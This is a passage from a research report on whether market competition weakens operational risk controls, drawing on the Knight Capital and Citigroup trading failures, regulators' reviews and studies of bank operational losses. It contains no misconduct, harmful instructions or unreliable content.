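Knight was changing its router because exchanges and market makers were competing for small investors' orders. Market makers had drawn these orders away from exchanges, and the NYSE created its programme partly to take business from Knight, according to Gandel's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). Knight relied heavily on this business. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, shows that market making earned $256 million before tax in 2011, while losses elsewhere reduced the whole company's earnings to $187 million. The report describes competition for orders as "intense".

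Popular accounts go further and describe a rush. Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco* describes trading firms scrambling to write code in a month and a half. Henrico Dolfing (2019), a consultant, writes that Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, insisted on joining the programme because giving up the orders without competing for them would have hurt profits. The SEC's order does not mention Joyce's insistence, though Dolfing may be right. Both accounts also date the SEC's approval of the programme to early June, but it came on 3 July.

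The gap between approval and launch was therefore only 29 days, shorter than in either account, but firms had started work before approval. According to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012), NYSE officials said that the details had been public since the previous October and that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012. The NYSE had an interest in saying so, but Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program To Rival NYSE Initiative* reported that Joyce also said the mishap wasn't the exchange's fault. Knight's rivals faced the same launch date and do not appear to have had similar trouble.

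Knight might have lost little by waiting a few weeks. On 9 August the whole programme handled about 2.7 million shares, less than 1 per cent of what Knight had traded by mistake on the first morning. Knight could not have known beforehand that volume would be this low, and the NYSE said it had told firms to begin with only a few stocks.

Knight was changing the router that week to compete for retail orders, and the launch date plausibly explains why the new code went in only days before it was needed. But the SEC's order does not show that Knight dropped a check to meet that date. Power Peg had been on the servers for nine years, and regardless of the launch, Knight had no rule requiring a second check.

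Competition between exchanges may also have raised the risk. By early August, Gandel reported, the NYSE had made 35 changes to its trading rules that year and Nasdaq had made 93. Another exchange, BATS, was already planning a rival retail programme. Most of the changes were minor, but each one that requires new software gives every trading firm another chance to miss a server when installing it, so a firm's risk can rise even if it cuts none of its controls.

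### What the failure cost Knight

The SEC refused to let Knight undo the trades, according to WatersTechnology's *KnightCo Looms, But First, Some History* (2012). Knight's annual report gives the loss as $468.1 million including legal and other costs, about two and a half times the company's pre-tax profit for 2011. Knight also wrote off $143 million of goodwill and other intangible assets, which *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) linked to its weaker brand and competitive position.

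Knight's share price fell 75 per cent in two days, and at least two financial institutions temporarily stopped trading with the firm (Rexrode, 2012, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*). Outside investors' shares had been worth about $839 million at the end of June. A 75 per cent fall from that value is roughly $630 million, well above the first estimate of the trading loss, $440 million. The comparison is rough because the share price also moved in July, but it suggests that investors expected Knight to lose future business as well as cash, or to give away much of the company to survive.

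Knight Capital Group's auditor said the loss raised substantial doubt about whether the company could stay in business. On 6 August, six investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. About $40 million of that went to fees and costs. In December, Knight agreed to merge with Getco, a trading firm that had taken part in the rescue, and the $1.4 billion deal closed in July 2013, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. The SEC's $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss.

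Customers seem to have been more forgiving than investors. In the first quarter of 2013, Knight Capital Group earned $148.8 million in net trading revenue, compared with $153.1 million a year earlier. But its payments for order flow, the fees a market maker pays brokers for sending it orders, rose from $21.7 million to $35.1 million. Knight may have had to pay more to win its customers back, although a change in the mix of orders could also explain the increase.

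Much of the $460 million went to the other side of Knight's trades. Some investors got worse prices and others got better ones, so Knight's owners probably lost more than society did. In the cost model from the first section, a firm in that position has enough incentive to spend adequately on controls, yet Knight did not have a second technician check the servers. A more likely explanation than weak incentives is that its managers misjudged the danger, which can happen in any market.

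### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London securities unit to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. Two regulators later investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute.

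A spreadsheet tool for building the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the bank's order system. The screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed behind that field was down, so the system had filled in a price of −1. Multiplied by 58 million units, this gave −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

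At 08:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were for soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block applied to any basket over $100 million, but because of the missing price, its warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window to confirm an order of about $196 billion.

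| Stage | Stock orders | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248 |
| Rejected on entry to the trading system | 7 | 7 |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | 189 |
| Suspended by controls during trading | 242 | 163 |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | 1.4 |

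The first two groups of rejected orders total the $255 billion that the bank's controls blocked before trading began, although the seven orders in the smaller group were rejected because of missing data and closed markets. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so most of the remaining sales had not reached an exchange when the trader stopped the algorithm.

An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The bank's monitoring staff did not connect the fall with its own order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234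 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

The trader had noticed something wrong at 09:07, while checking the desk's positions, and cancelled the order at 09:10. The bank lost $48 million.

### Four years of warnings

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The bank gave its London desk the same $4 billion block on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the failure. Another hard block, which rejected any order larger than 95 per cent of a share's average daily trading volume, would also have stopped the basket, but it covered only orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. A third control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened that limit from 5 to 15 per cent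 during the market turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the weaknesses to April 2018. The regulator criticised the unit's controls in its annual feedback in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in the order system, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. That November, they judged that only 61 per cent of the controls they tested in the business concerned were effective.

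The bank had already had smaller failures. In May 2018 it sent an exchange the buying half of a matched trade without the selling half and lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 its router sent about 600 orders a second in a single share, more than a million in all, until the exchange noticed. Four months earlier, the business had asked for certain checks in the router to be switched off because another system already ran them, and a software bug had also switched off the test for duplicate orders. The regulator does not say why the business wanted fewer checks. Speed is one possible reason, and if so, this is the closest either case comes to a firm removing a control to go faster.

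Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found, and an outside consultant confirmed some of the progress. The bank had also tried for a year to fill a vacancy on the monitoring team. Other firms probably had similar problems, since the regulator sent its August 2020 letter about weak trading controls to a number of firms and complained in it of slow progress across the industry.

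The FCA fined the unit £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, about £61.6 million in total after discounts for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. Fines can include any money a firm gained from its breach, but neither regulator found a gain that it could practicably measure. So there is no official figure for what Citigroup saved by not having these controls.

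### A specialist and a giant

The predictions of theories about competition and safety often depend on how much a firm stands to lose, which differed greatly between Knight Capital and Citigroup.

| | Knight | Citigroup's London unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the firm stopped the orders | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Trading loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Loss compared with 2011 or 2021 revenue | About a third of the company's | About 15 per cent of the business line's |
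| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million |
| New launch behind the failure | Yes | No |
| Similar controls already used elsewhere in the firm | Yes, for some strategies | Yes, in New York |
| What happened to the firm | Rescue, then merger | Continued as before |

Knight had weaker controls than Citigroup, even though it had more to lose from a trading error. Its franchise value depended heavily on one business, and a single bad morning could destroy it. Citigroup could easily absorb its $48 million trading loss, which was smaller than the fines that followed. Yet Citigroup had several layers of controls that worked, and it sold only about 0.3 per cent of the basket by value, while Knight had almost nothing between its router and the market. This suggests that fear of losing the franchise is not enough to produce good controls. Citigroup's controls may have been better because it had greater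 resources, closer supervision, or the benefit of ten more years of industry experience, including Knight's failure.

Both firms bore their own trading losses in full, but much larger losses could have harmed others. Knight's would have passed to its lenders and trading partners once its capital ran out. The potential external loss from Citigroup was far greater, because the Prudential Regulation Authority classes its London unit as a firm whose failure could significantly disrupt the British financial system. Citigroup's 2022 error also had some external cost, because anyone who sold European shares during the dip probably got a poor price. Nobody has published an estimate of that cost.

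Time pressure also explains Knight's failure better than Citigroup's. Citigroup was not launching anything, and it had nine years to copy a control from its own New York office. The control would barely have slowed normal trading or driven customers away from the desk, because no ordinary basket comes near $4 billion. Poor coordination inside a large organisation seems a better explanation than pressure to move faster than rivals. Competition for profit could still have kept the budget for such work small, but neither notice includes the spending figures needed to test this.

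### Why two failures cannot show that competition was the cause

Both cases are known because they went wrong, while firms that left old code on their servers or let traders dismiss 711 warnings without an accident do not appear in any enforcement notice. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on a web engineering blog, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that departures from procedure may be about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If so, a departure from procedure at Knight does little to explain why Knight failed and its rivals did not.

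The size of a loss also affects how people judge what came before it. Kitchen Soap asks whether readers would think Knight any more prudent if the same mistakes had cost it $1,000. The calculation above about a $1,000 check has this weakness, because in July 2012 the missed server was one of very many things that might have gone wrong, and checking them all would have cost far more than $1,000.

Regulators' documents are also limited as evidence on causes because regulators write them to establish whether a firm broke the rules. The SEC set out the controls that Knight lacked but did not investigate why it lacked them, how its managers weighed the cost or what its engineers were trying to achieve that week. Kitchen Soap points out that aviation has an accident investigation body separate from the regulator that enforces the rules, and that electronic trading has none. Settled cases are particularly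 poor sources on motives because the firm does not need to give its own account.

The other market makers faced the same launch date and avoided disaster, but that is only weak evidence against an effect of rushing. Suppose that rushing triples each firm's chance of disaster, from 1 to 3 per cent. The chance that nine firms all avoid disaster is then 76 per cent, compared with 91 per cent if rushing has no effect, so nine safe launches are likely either way.

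Measuring the effect of competition would require a natural experiment covering many firms, with records of their near misses as well as their failures. A single case can't measure that effect, but it can disprove a claim that has no exceptions. Knight's failure shows that firms don't always maintain cheap controls, even when their survival depends on them. Citigroup's shows that a control used in one office doesn't always spread to the rest of the firm. The Chicago Fed's interviews, in which trading firms gave their own reasons, are better evidence of motive than either case.

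### Ten firms that had not made headlines

Some evidence comes from firms that regulators chose for reasons other than an accident. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten principal (or proprietary) trading firms, including large, medium and small ones. British rules require such firms to assess their own controls every year, and the FCA read each firm's latest assessment and the evidence behind it. It then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas more closely.

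The FCA found that the firms' self-assessments and governance had improved since its similar review in 2018. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit, the kind of barrier that Knight's router lacked. The firms also released new algorithms slowly, beginning with small trades that staff watched closely. Many repeated the full approval process before using an established algorithm in a new market.

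The weaknesses were mostly in testing, documentation and oversight. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. Those that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations. Some had out-of-date policies or had not recorded who was responsible for a control. At some, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. The FCA found "significant variation" in sophistication and compliance, even after allowing for differences in the firms' size and complexity. It asked two of the ten firms for attestations (formal written assurances), according to its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

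These firms work under the same rules and in broadly similar markets, yet their controls differ a good deal, which is hard to explain if competition alone determines how good controls are. Competition might still explain part of the difference if some firms face stronger rivals than others, but the FCA published nothing on how much competitive pressure each firm faced or how much each firm spent. The sample is also small, much of the evidence is the firms' own paperwork, and the FCA does not say how it chose the firms.

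The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, which protect a trading firm's own capital. Surveillance for market abuse, such as price manipulation, mainly protects other investors, and here the FCA found weaknesses. Some firms had not done enough to update or invest in their systems, and at some firms a few employees had to deal with a very large number of alerts. We would expect firms that count only their own losses to behave this way, with or without competition.

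## Operational losses at banks

Large banks must record every operational loss above a set size, so their records of failure are far more complete than those of trading firms. Economists who studied hundreds of thousands of these losses found that large, fast-growing and complex banks lose the most. Very little of this research measures competition. The one study that directly compares losses with competition finds fewer losses after competition increases. The best-known theory of bank risk predicts the opposite, but the study's design is too weak to settle the question. The theory is also about bad loans, and only part of it applies to operational risk controls.

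### Theories of competition and bank lending

Until the 1980s, American law protected many banks from competition by restricting where they could open branches and how much interest they could pay on deposits. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley argued that this protection had kept banks careful. A protected bank earned high profits, and if it failed, its owners would lose its franchise value, the value of its future profits. Depositors gave the bank little reason to be careful, because the government insured their money and so they did not demand more interest from a riskier bank. As the restrictions were loosened, franchise values fell and owners had less to lose. Keeley found that banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that uninsured depositors considered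 these banks safer.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned the argument into a model. Each year a bank chooses between a safe investment and a gamble, and it chooses the safe one if

G ≤ p × V

where G is the extra profit from gambling this year, p is the chance that the gamble closes the bank, and V is the franchise value.

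The same condition can apply to operational risk controls. Suppose a bank earns $50 million a year and its franchise is worth ten times that, or $500 million. Dropping some checks would save $8 million this year and add 2 percentage points to the chance of a failure that closes the bank. The expected loss of franchise value is $10 million, so the bank keeps the checks. If new rivals halve its profit, the franchise is worth $250 million and the expected loss falls to $5 million, so the bank drops the checks.

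Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at borrowers. A bank with market power charges higher loan rates. A business that pays 12 per cent instead of 6 keeps less of the profit from a safe project, so it has more reason to try a risky one with a large payoff and leave the bank with the loss if it fails. Competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers more careful and the bank safer.

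Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that lower loan rates also reduce the interest a bank collects from borrowers who repay, which it needs to cover its losses on those who don't. In a market with few banks, the improvement in borrowers' behaviour can outweigh the lost interest, so a new entrant makes banks safer. In a crowded market, margins are already thin and another entrant makes failure more likely. The risk of failure therefore follows a U-shape as the number of banks rises.

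### From loans to controls

Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism does not carry over to operational failures, because borrowers do not decide whether a bank tests its software. The thin margins in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model still matter, but only because they leave a bank less income to absorb losses. A bank with $1 billion of loans and a 3 per cent margin earns $30 million, enough to absorb a $20 million processing error. With a 1 per cent margin it earns $10 million, and the same error reduces its capital. Competition therefore makes the error more dangerous but not more likely. Without the borrowers' side of the model, there is also no reason to expect a U-shape.

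Keeley's argument applies better here, but mainly to disasters. In 1995 a single trader, Nick Leeson, destroyed Barings Bank by losing about $1.3 billion. Such cases are rare. *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) reports that large American banking groups lose an average of about 0.03 per cent of their assets to operational failures each quarter. A bank's owners pay for an ordinary loss whether or not the franchise is valuable, so a fall in franchise value should barely change how hard the bank tries to prevent one. If Keeley's effect exists for controls, it should appear mostly in a bank's protection against catastrophes, which are too rare to study easily.

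Risky loans also differ from weak controls in that a risky borrower pays a higher interest rate, while nobody pays a bank extra for having poor controls. Conlon, Huan and Ongena (2020), in *Operational Risk Capital*, suggest that a bank benefits indirectly from neglecting its systems, risk management or compliance, because it has more cash in the short run. A bank with weak controls may also serve customers faster. If it approves loans in a minute, it can take business from a bank that spends a day checking them. The cost model in the first section calls this effect d, and none of these theories of lending includes it.

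Most of the evidence is about lending too. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* notes that studies have mainly looked at banks' solvency or the credit risk of their loans. In one of the most careful, *Bank Competition* (2016), Bushman, Hendricks and Williams measured competition by how often a bank's annual report mentions it. This captures pressure from rivals that an HHI may miss, such as nonbank lenders. However, managers may also blame competition for poor results. Using the deregulation of American banking as an instrumental variable, they found that competition raises the risk of individual banks and of the banking system. Banks facing more competition had looser lending standards and were slower to recognise loan losses.

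These are outcomes in lending and accounting, not operational failures. But Bushman and colleagues also found that competition pushes banks towards non-interest income, and Curti and colleagues found lower operational losses at banks that earn more of their revenue from loans. Competition could therefore raise operational losses by shifting banks from lending into businesses more prone to them. No study has tested both steps on the same banks.

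### What the loss records contain

Curti and colleagues analysed 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 American bank holding companies between 2001 and 2016. The Federal Reserve collects these records for its stress tests. Disputes over how banks had treated their customers accounted for most of the money lost.

| Type of loss | Share of dollars lost | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 79.6% | Mis-selling, breach of duty to a client, a faulty product |
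| Execution, delivery and process management | 12.0% | Failed or mistaken transactions |
| Business disruption and system failures | 0.5% | Computer outages |
| Everything else | 7.9% | Fraud, employment claims, damage to property |

The figure of 0.5 per cent understates the role of automated systems, because a loss involving software can fall into almost any category. Under the Basel definitions, a data-entry error like Citigroup's in 2022 is an execution failure, and hacking is external fraud. A settlement over a lending algorithm that discriminates against some applicants appears among the client losses. The categories do not record whether a person or a program made the mistake, so nobody can calculate the automated share from them. The records also leave out customers' losses, which in an outage may far exceed the bank's.

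Losses from misconduct are evidence about a bank's controls, though often about its controls on staff rather than on automated systems. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' knowledge. Better monitoring could have caught this earlier. Other large losses are weak evidence about the controls of the bank that paid. JPMorgan Chase's settlements of more than $13 billion over risky mortgages concerned loans sold by Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, two firms it bought in 2008.

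A second large collection of loss records comes from ORX, a group of banks that pool their data anonymously. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) studied more than 700,000 of these losses at 74 large banks worldwide. Nearly 14,000, or about 2 per cent, fell into the categories most clearly connected with computers, namely outages and breaches of system security. Their share of the money lost was also small, but it rose sharply around 2016. Cyber losses can be much larger in a bad year than in a typical one, and by one method they accounted for about a third of the capital banks would need to survive an extreme year of operational losses.

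In the ORX records, banks took 77 days on average to discover a technology failure and about 140 days to enter the loss in their accounts. For improper business practices, the average time from the event to the accounts was 827 days. Researchers can therefore match technology losses to the market conditions in which they occurred more easily than they can match misconduct losses. But misconduct accounts for most of the money lost, so results for total losses depend mainly on events that take longer to record and are less relevant to automated systems.

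The mix of losses may be changing. In *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty*, ORX reports continued high levels of external fraud in 2024. It partly attributes the many small frauds, such as tricking customers into sending money to criminals, to social media and the move to mobile banking.

### Size, growth and AI staff

Two more studies use the Federal Reserve's records. *Haste Makes Waste* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2020) examines whether a bank loses more when it grows quickly. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) examines whether banks that employ more people with AI skills lose more. All three studies report the change in losses associated with a difference of one standard deviation, a typical gap between one observation and the average.

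| Study | Sample | Difference between banks or periods | Change in quarterly losses per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curti and colleagues | 38 companies, 2001–2016 | About three times as large | Up $107 (40%) |
| Frame and colleagues | 38 companies, 2001–2018 | Growing 17 percentage points a year faster | Up $57 (24%) |
| McLemore and Mihov | 36 companies, 2010–2018 | A larger share of staff with AI skills | Up $68 (24%) |

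Curti and colleagues found that bigger banks have higher operational losses per dollar of assets, not just higher losses in total. They suggest two reasons. A complex organisation is harder to supervise, and a bank that expects the government to rescue it may take more risks or spend too little on risk management. Banks with more subsidiaries, more lines of business and greater importance to the financial system did have higher losses. But the largest banks tend to have all of these features, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters.

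Size itself may not be why the largest banks lose more than smaller ones. Frame and colleagues compared each bank with itself at different times, and in most of their estimates a bank had lower losses when it was larger, although this result was not robust. The cause may be something else about the largest banks, such as their business mix or culture.

The evidence on growth is stronger because it compares each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks. Losses rose when banks expanded but did not fall when they shrank. Growth in lending and deposits accounted for the increase. Acquiring another bank raised losses about one and a half times as much as the same amount of internal growth, and losses increased over the year after a merger, especially a large one. Banks that grew faster in 2005 and 2006 also lost more during the financial crisis,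 although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

Growth can raise losses if a bank adds customers faster than it adds trained staff and tested systems, or if it rewards employees for sales that turn out badly. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its 2017 size until it improved its controls. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025.

### Banks that hired AI specialists

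Of these studies, McLemore and Mihov's is the most closely related to automated systems. They identified AI specialists from online CVs and matched each bank's share of them to 259,408 losses. Banks with a larger share of specialists had higher losses from external fraud, problems with clients and system failures, and more very large losses. There was no clear relationship with internal fraud, workplace claims or damage to property, which AI would be unlikely to affect.

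Banks might hire AI specialists because their losses are already rising, so McLemore and Mihov used an instrumental variable: how many of a bank's scientists and engineers in 2010 had come from universities that were already strong in AI research. Banks with more of these graduates found it easier to hire AI specialists later, when demand surged. The result held with this instrument, and also after controlling for the universities' general strength in computer science. However, the sample is only 36 companies, and banks that recruit from leading universities may differ from others in ways that these checks don't account for.

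Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI staff, and the effect then faded. The effect was smaller at banks with strong risk management, although McLemore and Mihov had risk management data for only 17 of the companies and had to assume that risk management did not change after 2013. Both results suggest that some banks began using AI systems before their controls were ready and caught up later. They might have done so because they were racing rivals or because they underestimated a new technology. The main estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations because they account for a bank's size and growth but do not include a measure of competition. The data also end in 2018, before banks began using generative AI.

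### Complexity and the deregulation of the 1990s

Complexity is easier to separate from size because legal changes affected the complexity of some banks and not others. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 had kept most American banks out of the securities business. By the mid-1990s, some bank holding companies were doing limited securities business through "Section 20 subsidiaries", named after a section of the Act. Regulators began to relax the limits at the end of 1996, and in 1999 Congress removed most of those that remained. Banks that already had these subsidiaries could expand their securities business at once.

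Chernobai and colleagues compared these banks with banks that had not entered the business and with financial firms that the restrictions had never covered. Operational failures became more frequent and more costly at all three kinds of firm, but the increase was greatest at the banks the old limits had held back. The result held after they controlled for firm size. Over the same period, those banks' profits and share prices typically improved. Investors who judged the banks by those measures would have seen the benefits of expansion before the failures.

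The same reform increased competition, because banks were entering a market that securities firms had dominated. If this competition had caused the failures, they should have risen sharply at securities firms too. Chernobai and colleagues found a weaker trend at financial firms outside banking, which favours complexity as the explanation. This evidence is only indirect, because their comparison group included firms that did not face the new entrants.

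Chernobai, Jorion and Yu traced most of the publicly reported losses they studied to a breakdown of internal controls. According to Aldasoro and colleagues' summary, the firms that suffered losses tended to be younger and more complex, to pay their chief executives more in bonuses and share options, and to have more defences against takeover. Such defences protect managers from a buyer who might replace them, so this finding suggests that sheltered managers may run weaker controls. But the threat of a takeover comes from investors and rival managers, and it may be strong even in a market where customers have little choice.

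### Why competition is hard to separate from the rest

Size, growth, complexity and competition change together. Between 2000 and 2016 the four largest American bank holding companies increased their share of the industry's assets from 23 to 42 per cent, partly by buying other banks. A merger counts as growth, makes a bank larger and often more complex, and raises the HHI. If losses rise because the two banks' systems are incompatible, a researcher who compares losses with the HHI will find more losses in concentrated markets and could wrongly conclude that competition protects controls.

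A study can also underestimate the harm from competition if it holds bank growth constant, because a bank that faces new rivals may chase customers and suffer larger losses by growing too fast. But a bank may also grow quickly because its local economy is booming, and in that case a study that leaves growth out would wrongly attribute the resulting losses to competition.

A convincing test would use a change in the law that exposed some banks to new rivals without changing what those banks were allowed to do. It would follow losses from the date they began and separate technology failures from misconduct. The Federal Reserve's records are detailed enough for this because they identify the company, date and type of each loss. ORX's records do not identify the bank.

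### The direct evidence on competition

Aldasoro and colleagues had to work with whole regions because of that anonymity. They divided the world into about ten regions, such as the United States, Southern Europe and Africa, and compared each region's losses with its level of competition in earlier quarters. Their equation had this form:

log(losses ÷ income) = the region's usual level + an effect for each quarter + β × (competition in earlier quarters)

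They measure competition with the Boone indicator, which shows how much profit a bank loses when its costs are higher than its rivals'. The loss is larger in a competitive market because customers leave an inefficient bank for cheaper rivals. An indicator of −0.1 means that 1 per cent higher costs go with 0.1 per cent lower profits, and a more negative number means stronger competition.

They found that stronger competition came before lower operational losses, and they calculated that a one-standard-deviation rise in competition reduces losses as a share of income by 34 per cent. Leach (2022), one of the study's authors, gives a standard deviation of 0.15 in a later version. With the original coefficient of 2.1, that implies a fall of about 27 per cent. Both estimates are for a very large change in competition, because the indicator averaged only −0.087.

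Most of the effect came from a drop in the number of losses, and the rest from a fall in their average size that was not statistically significant. This makes the result more relevant to controls, because the most common events in the ORX records are transaction and processing errors, which everyday checks should prevent. Misconduct accounts for the largest share of the money lost. Measuring losses against income would tend to understate the effect, because competition usually reduces a bank's income, which makes the same losses look larger.

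There are several reasons to doubt this result. Aldasoro and colleagues assigned every bank in a region the same level of competition, although a lender in one country may face far stronger rivals than a lender in another. Their 446 quarterly observations come from about ten regions where competition probably changes slowly, so they contain much less information than 446 independent observations would. They also tested competition, credit booms and supervision in separate equations. If supervision improved in the same regions where competition increased, the estimated effect of competition would include the effect of better supervision.

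Another problem is that the study dates each loss by when the bank recorded it in its accounts. Banks typically record losses from misconduct more than two years after the event, and competition over the previous four quarters can't have caused misconduct that happened before then. They record processing errors after about 13 months on average, so the problem is less serious for the number of losses than for their value.

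If the relationship is real, one possible explanation is that banks improve their controls because customers can easily leave after a mistake. Another is that efficient banks take business from inefficient ones, which the Boone indicator also counts as stronger competition. Efficient banks may make fewer errors, in which case losses would fall without any bank changing its controls.

Leach's later version keeps the finding on competition. The abstract of the journal version that followed (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) repeats the findings on supervision and interest rates but does not mention competition. A limited search up to late 2026 found no other study that compares banks' operational or technology losses with a measure of competition. The research on bank competition therefore provides one weak piece of evidence that competition reduces operational losses, and no direct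 evidence that it increases them.

### Supervision

The same regional data show lower losses where supervision is stronger. Aldasoro and colleagues measured supervision with an index from 0 to 1, based on whether a country applies the latest Basel capital standard and whether its bank supervisor is independent of the government, inspects banks effectively and covers every financial institution. Their coefficient implies that a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with losses about 40 per cent lower in the following year, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3 and 64 per cent.

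Stronger supervision was also associated with faster discovery of losses. Faster discovery should increase recorded losses, at least for a while, which makes the finding more persuasive. The relationship was at least as strong for computer-related losses. However, the comparison has most of the same weaknesses as the one for competition, and countries that strengthen supervision often make other reforms at the same time.

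Leach found a similar pattern in separate data on cyber incidents across the economy. Financial firms suffered more incidents than any other sector, but banks and insurers lost less from them than other firms did. Leach suggests regulation and higher security spending as the likely reasons. There is little evidence on spending itself, but across sectors, higher spending on information technology was associated with less costly incidents.

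### The Basel II capital charge

Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation, introduced a separate capital requirement for operational risk. All European banks had to meet it from 2007, but in the United States it applied to only a few of the most important banks. Conlon and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing European banks with similar American banks that did not have to hold the new capital.

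Operational losses fell at the European banks relative to the American ones, by up to 90 per cent in some estimates. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the change. Conlon and colleagues still found the reduction when they excluded losses from the financial crisis, including legal costs. Losses from outside events did not fall, which is consistent with the improvement coming from better management inside the banks.

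The charge did not work simply by making banks hold more money. Regulators had designed Basel II to leave the total capital of an average bank about the same. What mattered was how a bank calculated its charge, and it could choose among three methods:

- Under the basic method, the bank held capital equal to 15 per cent of its average gross income.
- Under the standardised method, the percentage varied with the line of business, and the bank had to show that it managed operational risk well.
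- Under the advanced method, the bank used its own statistical models, often based on its past losses, and had to meet similar requirements for risk management.

Losses fell at banks using the standardised and advanced methods but not at those using the basic one. Under the standardised method, a bank could not reduce its charge by preventing losses, because the charge depended only on its income. The requirement to prove good risk management therefore explains the improvement better than the charge's financial incentive does. However, banks chose their own methods, and those already planning to improve their controls may have been more willing to accept the stricter conditions.

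The size of the effect is also uncertain. The new rule arrived just as the financial crisis began, and the crisis affected American and European banks differently. Excluding losses that clearly came from the crisis may not remove all of that difference. The loss data also come from a commercial database that relies on public reports, although Conlon and colleagues tried to account for changes in disclosure by controlling for each bank's media coverage.

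Basel II was a common rule for banks in Europe, but the study cannot show whether having a common rule mattered, because it does not compare banks that faced strong and weak competition. Losses fell only at banks that had capital to spare before the change, which shows that a common rule can have uneven effects. Conlon and colleagues argue that banks close to their capital limits underinvest, for example by putting off updates to their core systems, while better-capitalised banks have a franchise worth protecting. The judgment-proof argument also predicts underinvestment when owners have little of their own money at stake.

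Losses fell at banks where large institutional investors held few of the shares, but not where they held many. Conlon and colleagues suggest that these investors had already been pressing their banks to manage operational risk, so the new rule made less difference.

Basel III replaces all three methods with a single standardised one and lets national regulators decide whether a bank's past losses should affect its capital requirement. Where regulators exclude past losses, preventing losses will not lower a bank's requirement, and the pressure to improve controls will have to come from supervisors, investors or customers.

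## Data security in hospitals and software companies

Research on bank losses includes only one direct test of the effect of competition, but research on data security includes several, with conflicting results. Among American hospitals, more competition was associated with more data breaches. Software companies fixed a security flaw faster when a rival's product had the same flaw, but makers of web browsers, which are free, fixed flaws faster when they had fewer rivals. The results conflict partly because a patient choosing a hospital cannot tell how well it protects medical records, while a software buyer can find out which supplier fixed a known flaw first.

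### Breaches in competitive hospital markets

Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, studied about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between January 2006 and August 2011. They grouped the hospitals into 381 local markets, each a town or city and its commuting area, and calculated each market's HHI from the hospitals' shares of beds. The average HHI was about 4,000, which indicates high concentration. Most markets had no breach.

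They related breaches to concentration with an equation of this form:

expected breaches = exp(β₀ + β₁ × HHI + β₂ × hospital beds + β₃ × other features of the market)

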